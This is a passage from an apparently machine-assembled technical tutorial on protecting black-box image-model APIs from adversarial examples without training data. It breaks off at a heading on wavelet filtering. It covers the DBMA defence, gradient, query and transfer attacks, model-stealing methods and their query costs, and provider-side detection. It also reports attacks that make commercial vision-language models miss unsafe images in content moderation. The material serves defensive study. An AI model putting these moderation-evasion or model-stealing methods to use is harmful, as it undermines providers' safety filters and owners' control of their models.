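# Defending black-box machine-learning APIs against adversarial examples without training data

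## Defining the threat and what the defender can use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In an altered photograph of a school bus, a person may notice at most a faint texture, while the model may label the bus as an ostrich. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found it in every major family of image model.

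Many companies sell access to a model through an API (an interface that accepts a request over the network and returns an answer) but keep the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually the training data to themselves. Whoever has to protect such a model, the *target model*, can neither repair it nor study the examples it was trained on. The defender can still imitate the target model by querying it, clean inputs before they reach it, and restrict customers whose queries look like an attack. The *defended API* is the target model plus these additions. Almost all published tests of such measures use image classifiers, though a few recent ones use vision-language models, which take a picture and reply in text. These tests give no grounds for confidence that the measures work on audio, text or tabular data.

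### Budgets and accuracy in numbers

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Take a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the sum is above zero. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.6. An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, so a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale could become anything from 112 to 128. If the attacker moves each number against the sign of its weight, every change lowers the score, for a total drop of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The picture now scores −0.36, and the model no longer labels it "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. Real networks are far more complex, but many tiny coordinated changes can add up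 in a similar way.

The limit of 8/255 is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. The attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Other attackers work under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change, or alter a few pixels by any amount. Results under different kinds of limit are not comparable.

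Suppose a model labels 92 of 100 unaltered test images correctly, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 makes it fail on 60 of those 92. Its *clean accuracy* is 92%, and its *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs it still answers correctly under attack, is 32%. A defence might raise robust accuracy to 55% but lower clean accuracy to 84%. If all errors are equally harmful, this defence is worthwhile only when more than about a quarter of inputs are adversarial. That threshold is much lower where errors under attack are more harmful than ordinary ones, as at a face-recognition gate. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless unless the attack and budget are reported with it, because a stronger attack on the same model gives a lower number.

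### Who defends a model from the outside

A firm that builds a product on a vendor's image model is in this position, as is a contractor hardening a system the client bought elsewhere. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) starts from the commercial case, in which companies expose a model only through an API and withhold its training data as proprietary or sensitive. Much of what follows discusses the paper's defence, DBMA.

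Privacy produces the same situation inside a single organisation. A hospital's security team may have to protect a diagnostic model without permission to view the patient scans it was trained on. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *DataFreeShield*, identify medical and biometric data as the hard cases because public substitutes are difficult to find. The weights can be sensitive too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, note that an owner may refuse to share details of a model because they could expose private records through model inversion, a technique for reconstructing training data from a trained model.

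The standard remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, and none of these defenders can use it. It solves

min over θ of the average over i of [ max over x′ᵢ of L(f_θ(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the inner step finds the altered version x′ᵢ that makes the loss L (a measure of error) as large as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on those altered versions. An API customer cannot change θ and does not have the training images or their labels. Even an owner with full access may find retraining too much work. Zhang and colleagues judge it impractical to retrain all of the many existing models for different diseases, which were built on hundreds of neuroimaging datasets.

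The defender can put a *preprocessor* P in front of the target model f, so that the system computes f(P(x)). A preprocessor is any operation that changes an input before f receives it. It may be a fixed filter, a trained repair network or a *purifier*, which uses a generative model to remove the perturbation. Because P also processes harmless inputs, it can reduce accuracy on clean data. Outside users interact with the combined system f(P(x)) as the API, so Nayak and colleagues let their attacker query the combined system. Query limits are based on a customer's sequence of inputs and don't change the individual inputs.

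### The attacker's three routes

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. The first model is a *surrogate*, an imitation or relative of the target whose gradients the attacker can calculate. A gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. An attacker can get a surrogate by *model stealing*, which means querying the API, collecting its answers and training a copy on them. Defenders also use model stealing, and Nayak and colleagues test the case where both sides use the same method. Against vision-language models, the attacker often does not need to steal a model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows nothing of the target's architecture or weights and computes everything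 on freely available image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of features. Such an attacker need not query the target until the image is finished, so a query limit would not interfere with creating it.

*Query attacks* find the perturbation by repeatedly querying the API under attack. If the API returns a confidence score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. The attacker moves the input x by a small step μ in a random direction u, computes (L(x + μu) − L(x))/μ from the returned scores, and averages over many directions. ZOO and NES use this method. Square Attack, which is also score-based, tries square patches and keeps the ones that help. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a score-based attack on two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition. Within 400 queries per image, it lowered the confidence in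 the correct class, sometimes to zero, by changing fewer than 50 pixels. However, it could change those pixels by any amount, and a drop in confidence is a weaker result than a wrong answer.

Some services return only the top label, and then the attacker has to feel for the boundary between two answers. For a direction v, let

g(v) = min { r > 0 : f(x + r·v) ≠ y }

be the shortest distance at which the label changes from the correct y to something else. The attacker can find g(v) by binary search, since each query settles whether a given distance is far enough. One common family of attacks then reverses the direction on a block of pixels, keeps the reversal if the distance shrinks, and goes on to smaller blocks until the distance fits the budget.

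Hiding scores used to force attackers to make very many queries, but the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer. It chooses its first direction from the image's frequency content, which takes no queries, and then reverses coherent patches instead of arbitrary blocks. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 75% within 200 and 97.5% within 1,000. HopSkipJumpAttack, an older label-only method, succeeded on 20.5% within 1,000. The new attack needed only about 10 to 20 queries on the commercial image-labelling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, although one setting allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel value, which a careful viewer may well notice.

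An attack that needs fewer queries also takes less time. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 transactions a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take 50 minutes, while 20 queries take one minute.

### PGD, AutoAttack, BPDA and EOT

Nearly every test of a defence uses the same four attack techniques. They rely mainly on gradients, so an outsider runs them on a surrogate model, while a researcher who has the weights can run them directly on the target model.

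Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small step many times: xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign ∇L(f(xₜ₋₁), y)). Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π brings the result back within the budget if the step exceeded it.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the last is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

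Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker handle preprocessors that have no useful gradient, such as a filter that rounds values or sets some of them to zero. The attacker runs the real filter on the image but replaces it with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. This function often just returns its input unchanged, which is good enough because a decent filter changes little of the image.

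Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against defences that involve randomness. If P randomly shifts each image or adds random noise to it, the gradient from a single run is unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs and uses the average to build a perturbation, which then works against the defence as it usually behaves.

An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence, usually uses BPDA and EOT. If an evaluation omits them, a filter can appear robust merely because it disrupts the attacker's gradient calculations.

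### What "data-free" leaves in

Several defences reportedly work without the training data or without the weights, but their other requirements differ a great deal. DBMA uses model stealing to obtain a surrogate, then filters and repairs each image. ZO-AE-DS, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a denoiser by querying the model. DataFreeShield retrains the model on synthetic images. DAD, a 2022 defence from the same group as DBMA, detects suspicious inputs and corrects them. DiffPure, published the same year by Weili Nie and others, cleans inputs with a diffusion model (a generator that learns to turn noise into images).

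| Method | What it takes from the target model | Original training data | Proxy or other real data | Pretrained generator | Unlabelled test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBMA | Scores, through queries | No | Yes, to train its own generator | No | No |
| ZO-AE-DS | Scores, through queries | Yes, to train the denoiser | No | No | No |
| DataFreeShield | Weights | No | No | No | No |
| DAD | Predictions; no retraining | No | Yes, for an auxiliary model | No | Yes, for calibration |
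| DiffPure | Nothing; no retraining | Not directly | Through the generator, whose training images must cover the domain | Yes | No |

The term "data-free" has different meanings in this literature. Nayak and colleagues use it when the defender lacks the original training data, but their defense, DBMA, still needs real images from another source (proxy data) to train the generator that produces its synthetic images. Lee and colleagues use no real images at all. Their method, DataFreeShield, starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model assigns it to a chosen class. This requires full access to the model's weights, including the statistics that some layers store during training, so API customers can't use it.

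DAD needs no training data but calibrates on test inputs, and Lee and colleagues object that this could count as a data leak. The objection is stronger for a benchmark, where the test set should stay unseen, than for a running service, which receives unlabelled inputs all day. The service can calibrate on those inputs unless privacy rules forbid the security team from keeping them.

Their complaint about DiffPure is more serious in practice. DiffPure needs a diffusion model already trained on images that cover the target's domain. Such models are easy to download for everyday photographs, but a team defending a tissue-slide classifier may find none, and would then need the data it lacks to train one.

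ZO-AE-DS treats the model as a true black box but trains its denoiser on the model's training set. The training objective adds noise to an image, denoises it, and compares the result with the original, both directly and through the model's outputs on the two images. Neither comparison needs labels, so a defender could try proxy images instead, though how much accuracy this would lose is unknown. Of the five methods, only DBMA suits a defender who has only queries and some unrelated pictures, although DiffPure is an alternative where a suitable generator exists.

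### Attacks on commercial APIs in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary image-labelling services are fairly easy to fool with transfer attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that the average accuracy of services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei fell from 60.28% on unaltered images to 22.9% under GRA, a transfer attack from 2023.

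Vision-language models need a different measure because they describe images in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Researchers therefore test targeted attacks, in which they perturb a source image and ask the model to describe it. A second model compares that description with a description of an unrelated target image, and the attack succeeds if the similarity passes a threshold.

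Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three public versions of CLIP, an image encoder that links pictures to text, as surrogates. At every step, their attack crops the image at random and moves the crop's features towards those of the target image, so that recognisable traces of the target build up in the perturbation. With a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 95% of images against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, 94% against o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and only 37% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, success fell to 82% with a budget of 8/255 and to 26% with 4/255.

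Those headline figures use a lenient threshold of 0.3. Under a stricter test, which required the description of the altered image to contain every keyword the team had assigned to the target, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded only 13% of the time. Later work mostly sets the threshold at 0.5. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, ran the same attack with the same three surrogates at that threshold and measured success rates of 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The fall from 95% for OpenAI's models may be due as much to the threshold as to any gain in robustness. The success rate on Claude rose despite the higher threshold.

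Attacks have improved faster than models have hardened. Nie and colleagues' own method aligns features from several late layers of the surrogates, whereas earlier attacks used only the last layer. Its average success rate on ten commercial models is 77.1% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. On six of those models, the success rate was 81.4% at that budget and 47.7% at 8/255. Generating one adversarial image takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card and requires no queries to the target. Newer model versions are not reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

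The most recent models in these tests come from August 2026. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked five of them with 1,000 image pairs each, again at 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Their attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of pairs against the three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% against Claude Opus 5 and 81% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier attack averaged 45% on the same five models.

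A wrong caption is fairly harmless, so Nie and colleagues also tested content moderation, where the model has to say whether a picture is unsafe. Across four categories, including violence and illegal activity, GPT-5.5 flagged an average of 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after. Claude Opus 4.8's average fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help. In the captioning test on GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images with reasoning off and 70% at high effort. Li and colleagues, who saw similar behaviour in 2025, suggested that the reasoning happens only in text, after the image encoder has misread the picture.

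If they are right, a defence has to process the image before it reaches the encoder, as a preprocessor does. Jia and colleagues tested six preprocessors, some simple and some learned, on six commercial models, using 100 image pairs per model. Their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence, 80.3% with JPEG compression and 58.7% with DISCO, a trained image-repair model. The attack was not adapted to any of the six preprocessors.

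## Obtaining synthetic data and a surrogate through the API

Training a network to repair images requires examples and a way to tell which changes to its weights would improve the target model's answers. The API provides neither directly, so Nayak and colleagues begin DBMA with model stealing, in which they query the target model and train a surrogate to imitate it. The queries also give them a set of synthetic images labelled by the target model. In most of their tests, the target model is AlexNet, a small, early classifier, and the surrogate is ResNet-18, a larger network.

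They need the surrogate's gradients for two jobs. One is making adversarial examples for the repair network to practise on, which they do by attacking the surrogate. The other is training the repair network itself. If R is the network, φ its weights and L the error in the classifier's answer, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂R(x) · ∂R(x)/∂φ.

The defender built R, so they can compute ∂R(x)/∂φ exactly. But ∂L/∂R(x) depends on the classifier's internals, which the API hides, so the defender computes it on the surrogate instead.

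A defender could also estimate ∂L/∂R(x) with fresh queries at every training step, as ZO-AE-DS does. Building a surrogate takes many queries at the start but almost none afterwards, so the defender can retrain the repair network as often as necessary. However, a surrogate may agree with the target model on nearly every label and still respond differently to small changes in the input. A smaller surrogate also weakens the defence somewhat. When Nayak and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with AlexNet or a half-size AlexNet as the defender's surrogate, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about one to five percentage points, depending on which models the defender and the attacker used.

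### Black-Box Ripper step by step

DBMA gets its surrogate using *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020), which first trains a generator on proxy images without querying the API. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. It is usually part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

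A generator trained on beds and bottles produces more beds and bottles, and a target model that knows only ships and horses will rarely label them with confidence. The method therefore searches for latent vectors whose pictures the target model does label confidently:

1. Choose a class at random and draw 30 latent vectors, with every number between −3 and 3.
2. Turn each vector v into a picture G(v), send it to the target model T, and compute the error V(v) = Σᵢ (Tᵢ(G(v)) − yᵢ)². Here Tᵢ is the probability returned for class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest.
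3. Stop if the lowest error is below 0.02. With ten classes, the target model then gives the chosen class a probability of at least 0.86.
4. Otherwise keep the ten best vectors, make 20 copies from among them, add random noise to the copies, and go back to step 2. After ten rounds, accept the best picture so far.
5. Train the surrogate S on the finished pictures by minimising the cross-entropy −Σᵢ Tᵢ(x) log Sᵢ(x), which is lowest when its probabilities match the target model's.

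Bărbălău and colleagues aimed for accuracy and did not try to save queries, but their settings imply a rough range. The first round takes 30 queries, and each later round takes 20 if the defender stores earlier answers. One picture would therefore need 30 to 210 queries, and a set of 50,000 would need 1.5 to 10.5 million. Generating new pictures throughout training, instead of reusing a fixed set, would take many more.

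They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The target model, AlexNet, had an accuracy of 82.5%, and the best surrogate reached 79.0%. The search helps most when the proxy images are a poor match. In a test on ten species of monkey, with a generator trained on celebrity faces, the surrogate's accuracy was 57.3% without the search and 69.4% with it, compared with 77.4% for the target model.

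The resulting pictures may not look like the class they are labelled as. One search started from a picture of a dog, with the bald uakari, a monkey with orange fur and a red face, as the target class. In the final picture, the dog's snout had become a red stain. The picture does not really look like a monkey, but the target model labelled it a bald uakari with 99.98% confidence. The surrogate learned enough from such pictures to classify real monkeys, probably because image classifiers rely heavily on texture. However, a repair network trained on them would learn to restore images quite unlike those it will receive in use.

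Confidently labelled pictures also have a drawback, because they tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, and adversarial examples work by crossing those boundaries. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) criticise methods whose pictures the surrogate already labels confidently, since it learns little about the target model from them. Their own method generates samples close to the boundaries and spreads them evenly across classes.

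### Training a generator to find disagreement

Two other methods need no real images at all. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, start with an untrained generator and an untrained surrogate and train them in turn. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the surrogate and the target model disagree, and the surrogate learns to remove the disagreement:

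min over S, max over G, of the average over z of D(T(G(z)), S(G(z))),

where z is a random latent vector and D measures the difference between two answers.

MAZE sets D to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ Tᵢ log(Tᵢ/Sᵢ), a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. DFME, the method of Truong and colleagues, uses Σᵢ |tᵢ − sᵢ|, where t and s are logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. An API usually returns only the probabilities, so DFME takes their logarithms and subtracts the mean. This recovers the logits almost exactly because the true logits average close to zero. The choice of loss matters because the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the surrogate improves, leaving the generator little to learn from. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, DFME's surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with the logit loss and 76.7% with the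 KL divergence.

Training the generator requires the target model's gradient, which both methods estimate by comparing its answers to a picture and to slightly altered copies, as score-based query attacks do. A generator has millions of weights, so they estimate the gradient only for the picture's 3,072 numbers and then calculate the effect on the weights exactly. With m altered copies per picture, one training round takes

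B × (N_G(m + 1) + N_S) queries,

where B is the number of pictures in a batch, and N_G and N_S count the training steps for the generator and the surrogate. MAZE uses B = 128, N_G = 1, N_S = 5 and m = 10, or 2,048 queries a round, of which only 31% train the surrogate. DFME sets m = 1, which raises that share to 71%. An estimate from a single random direction is very inaccurate but still points towards more disagreement, and this proved sufficient. When Truong and colleagues reversed the direction at random half the time, the surrogate never got past 20%.

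Kariyappa and colleagues report that their method, MAZE, produced a surrogate with 89.85% accuracy after 30 million queries, against 92.26% for the target model. They declined to share their code with Truong and colleagues, who tried to reproduce MAZE and reached only 45.6%. Truong and colleagues' own method reached 89.9% with 30 million queries, against a target accuracy of 95.5%.

These totals leave out failed attempts. *Data-Free Model Extraction* does not count the queries used to tune the method, although early experiments suggested that accuracy was sensitive to the settings. *MEGEX* (2021), which builds on DFME, describes a few runs in which the surrogate did not train at all. It restarted any run whose accuracy was still below 40% after 10 million queries, and a defender who is charged per query would have to pay for those failed runs too.

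### Learning from labels alone

If the API returns only the top label, Black-Box Ripper's error V(v) is 0 when the label is right and 2 when it is wrong, so the search cannot use it to rank wrongly labelled pictures by how close they are to the target label. DFME has a similar problem, because a tiny change to a picture rarely changes its label.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoid the problem by training the generator on the surrogate's gradients. Their method, DFMS-HL, gives the generator the loss

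L_G = L_adv + λ Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ.

The term L_adv comes from a discriminator and keeps the generated images similar to the proxy images. In the second term, αⱼ is the average probability that the surrogate assigns to class j across a batch. The sum is lowest when all classes are equally common, so minimizing it pushes the generator to cover every class. The surrogate trains on the target model's labels with cross-entropy. Training the generator takes no queries, so every query produces a labelled example for the surrogate.

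On CIFAR-10, DFMS-HL used 8 million queries, plus 100,000 for setup. With proxy images from 40 classes of the similar CIFAR-100 benchmark, the surrogate reached 92.06% accuracy, against 95.59% for the target model. Sanyal and colleagues also replaced the real images with 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles, and the surrogate reached 84.51%. A version that uses the target model's scores reached 91.24% with the same shapes, but it took 20 million queries.

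Drawn shapes are much less useful when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, where the target model's accuracy was 78.52%, the surrogate reached 72.83% with CIFAR-10 as proxy data but only 43.56% with drawn shapes.

DBMA works nearly as well when the API returns only labels. When Nayak and colleagues obtained the defender's surrogate with DFMS-HL, which needs only labels, instead of Black-Box Ripper, clean accuracy fell from 73.77% to 72.45%, and robust accuracy against the same attacker hardly changed. DBMA's later steps also need only labels from the target model.

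### The bill

The table assumes a price of $1 per 1,000 images, roughly what large cloud providers have long charged for basic image labelling. Volume discounts would reduce the larger bills.

| Method | Real images | Answers used | Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, target and surrogate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Ripper | Proxy data | Scores | 1.5–10.5 million, estimated for 50,000 pictures | 82.5% and 79.0% | $1,500–$10,500 |
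| MAZE | None | Scores | 30 million | 92.3% and 89.9% | $30,000 |
| DFME | None | Scores | 20 million | 95.5% and 88.1% | $20,000 |
| DFMS-HL with drawn shapes | None | Labels | 8.1 million | 95.6% and 84.5% | $8,100 |
| DFMS-HL with 40 CIFAR-100 classes | Proxy data | Labels | 8.1 million | 95.6% and 92.1% | $8,100 |

Time can be a tighter limit than money. At ten queries a second, 8.1 million queries take more than nine days and 20 million take 23 days. At 20 queries a minute, the free-tier limit on Microsoft's face service, 8.1 million would take about nine months. A hospital that runs the target model on its own machines pays only for computing.

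Newer methods need fewer queries, but still millions. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) allows DFME 30 million queries on CIFAR-10 and allows two later labels-only methods, DisGUIDE and MetaDFME, 10 million each. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another approach, which saves queries by creating examples near the decision boundaries and reusing them.

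All of these figures are for tiny images. Kariyappa and colleagues found that the number of queries needed seems to grow with input size and task difficulty. A typical classifier for full-size photographs takes 224-by-224-pixel color images, each with 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A defender with such a model should expect to pay for more queries and should try a small pilot first.

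### How much the proxy images matter

In the simplest form of model stealing, the attacker sends real proxy images to the API and trains a surrogate on the answers, without a generator. Truong and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% accuracy. With CIFAR-100 images, the surrogate reached 93.5%, higher than DFME reached without any data. With SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached at most 66.6%, and with the handwritten digits of MNIST, 37.2%. CIFAR-100 works so well because both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection of photographs.

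Easy tasks are more forgiving. A surrogate for a model trained on SVHN scored over 84% after training on nothing but random noise.

Variety also matters. Bărbălău and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the proxy data and compared their method with Knockoff Nets, which queries with the proxy images themselves:

| CIFAR-100 classes used as proxy data | 90 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
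| Knockoff Nets | 74.5% | 65.7% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |

Searching a generator's latent space makes up for much of the variety missing from a narrow proxy set. The search adds 33.5 points when the proxy data cover six classes, but only 4.5 points when the data are varied.

A generator cannot fully make up for poor proxy data. In tests by Sanyal and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 84.83% accuracy with images of house numbers as proxy data, hardly better than with drawn shapes. It reached 92.26% with Tiny ImageNet, a varied collection of everyday photographs.

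How far DBMA's results apply elsewhere depends partly on the data used to train its generator. Its published code for SVHN refers to a generator trained on 90 CIFAR-100 classes, which have little to do with house numbers. If the CIFAR-10 experiments used the same generator, their proxy images were unusually close to the missing training data. A team protecting a tissue-slide classifier would rarely have proxy images that close to the classifier's training data.

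Even a few real images could help such a team. Kariyappa and colleagues tested a variant of MAZE that uses 100 examples from the target model's training set. It needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries than MAZE, and the surrogate reached at least 97% of the target model's accuracy. A firm that receives pictures from customers could try 100 of those instead, if its privacy rules allow. Truong and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of queries by training a rough surrogate on whatever proxy images are available and then improving it with DFME.

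### Text-to-image models as a source of data

Commercial image generators can now draw most everyday objects, so a defender may not need to collect proxy images or train a GAN. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume only that the names of the target model's classes are public, as they usually are for a commercial service. They use a generator such as DALL-E to make pictures of each class and discard any that the target model labels differently.

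The remaining pictures tend to show all of the object's typical features too clearly. Ye and colleagues therefore add increasing amounts of random noise to each picture until the target model changes its answer, and keep the noisy versions made before the change. Finally, they measure the distance between the target model's output for each picture and the average output for every other class, and remove pictures whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the mean. They report that attacks built on these data work about as well as attacks with access to the target model's training data and parameters.

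The noise step's weakness for a defender is that the noisy pictures show how the target model behaves under random changes, which mostly cancel out, while an attacker looks for the worst possible change. The defender therefore still has to attack the surrogate to get suitable training examples.

Text-to-image models, like DiffPure, are also limited to what their training images covered. They work well for common subjects such as trucks and frogs, but for a rare tumour or a factory's own machine parts they may produce something plausible but wrong. The target model may then accept the image, as it accepted the dog with the red stain.

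### Missing classes

Generators tend to produce more images of some classes than others. Before Sanyal and colleagues added their class-balancing term, their generator produced very few images that the target model labelled as cars, deer or frogs. The term spread the images evenly across the classes and raised the surrogate's accuracy by about six percentage points.

The problem persists in recent work, even with full access to the target model's weights. In *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled images from a generator midway through training on CIFAR-10. Birds and frogs were fairly clear, while weaker classes looked like abstract noise. The paper attributes this partly to the target model, which is more accurate on some classes than others and so guides the generator unevenly.

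A surrogate that never recognises deer can still score 90% on a ten-class test, so overall accuracy can hide a missing class. A repair network trained with that surrogate would get no useful training signal for deer. The defender should count how many synthetic images the target model assigns to each class and look at a sample from every class. Black-Box Ripper chooses classes at random and so aims for equal numbers, but it accepts the best image after ten rounds even if the target model still gives the intended class low confidence. If searches for a class often end without reaching the 0.02 threshold, that class may be poorly covered.

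A defender also cannot measure the surrogate's accuracy as researchers do, because researchers use real, labelled test images. The defender can instead measure how often the surrogate and the target model agree on images not used in training. Agreement on synthetic images alone may be misleadingly high, so some test images should come from the service's real traffic or a different source of proxy data.

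### Providers that detect or mislead

A provider can't distinguish a defender building a surrogate from someone stealing the model. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) presents a system designed to stop data-free model stealing, which would also stop DBMA's first step.

Model-Guardian checks queries for the traces that generators leave in their images. It feeds each query into a separate, pretrained network and calculates the gradient of that network's summed output with respect to the image. This removes most of the image's content and makes the traces easier to see. Three detectors, trained on synthetic images from DFME, a GAN and a diffusion model respectively, then classify the gradient. If any detector returns a positive result, Model-Guardian marks the query as malicious.

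For a marked query, the system adds the same number r to every class probability and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p″ᵢ = (pᵢ + r) / (1 + Kr),

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and r = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.25, and one close to zero becomes about 0.08. The order of the classes stays the same, so an honest customer whose picture triggers a false alarm still gets the right top label. Once a customer has sent 50,000 queries, the system ends the service if more than half were malicious.

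Yang and colleagues tested seven stealing methods on CIFAR-10. Model-Guardian reduced the surrogates' accuracies from between 35% and 94% to between 11% and 15%, where guessing would give 10%. The cut-off causes most of the drop. Flattened scores alone left DFME's surrogate at 53.5%, while detection and the cut-off without flattened scores reduced it to 15.2%. A Black-Box Ripper user, who needs 30 to 210 queries per picture, would get only about 240 to 1,700 pictures from 50,000 queries.

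Switching to a text-to-image model would not avoid detection. In batches of 50 images, Model-Guardian recognised 95% of those from DALL-E and 94% of those from an early version of Stable Diffusion, with false alarms in 1% to 2% of batches of real images.

Altered answers are harder to notice than a blocked account, but a defender can check for them with a few dozen extra queries. If the clearest photographs never get a score near 1, or no class gets one near 0, the service may be flattening its scores. If clear photographs get sharp scores and synthetic pictures never do, the service may be treating synthetic queries differently, although a model whose answers are unaltered also gives unfamiliar pictures lower scores. Sending the same picture twice can reveal whether the service adds random noise. Sanyal and colleagues point out that defences which preserve the top label do not work against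 a method that uses only labels, so DFMS-HL would still work with flattened scores, but not with a blocked account.

### Private information in the synthetic images

A defender may choose synthetic data because the real images are private, but synthetic images can also reveal private information. Model inversion, one of the attacks that Ye and colleagues study, can reconstruct a typical example of each class from the target model's outputs. Black-Box Ripper does something very similar when it searches for an image that the target model confidently assigns to a chosen class. In a face-recognition system, each class is a person, so if the generator produces realistic faces, the search could produce a recognisable likeness of someone who never agreed to appear in a test set.

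The risk grows with the quality of the proxy data. With a generator trained on cats and dogs, the search for a bald uakari produced an image of a dog with a red stain, which reveals little about the monkey photographs. A generator trained on similar monkeys would probably come much closer to the originals, and would also produce a better surrogate.

The surrogate also needs protection. Sanyal and colleagues warn that a stolen model can be used for membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A hospital's security team should therefore store the synthetic scans and the surrogate under the same rules as the target model, and should not share them with an outside contractor just because the scans show no real patients.

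### Permission to imitate the model

A defender is bound by the API's terms of use even when their intentions are good. Commercial AI contracts commonly forbid reverse engineering, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A surrogate used only to train a filter does not compete with the vendor's product, but it is a deliberate copy of the model's behaviour, so a broad clause could cover it. The text-to-image model's provider may have its own rules about training on the images it generates.

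Building a surrogate through an API requires the model owner's permission. A firm that builds on a vendor's API needs the vendor's consent. A contractor hardening such a system for a client also needs it, because the client cannot waive the vendor's terms. A hospital team needs approval from whoever controls the model and whoever is responsible for the patient data behind it.

A written agreement should state how many queries the defender may send, exempt the account from detection and altered scores, and say who may keep the surrogate and when they must delete it. It is also worth asking the owner to calculate gradients on the defender's images without revealing the weights. This would make the surrogate and most of its queries unnecessary.

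## Filtering inputs and choosing how much detail to keep

With a surrogate, the defender can make adversarial examples and measure how well a filter removes their perturbations. DBMA's filter is based on Nayak and colleagues' comparison of clean images with attacked versions of them. The attacks had changed fine detail, such as edges and texture, far more than broad areas of light and colour, relative to the original strength of each. Deleting all fine detail would remove much of the perturbation, but classifiers also rely on that detail to tell similar classes apart. DBMA therefore deletes all but the strongest details.

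### The wavelet filter

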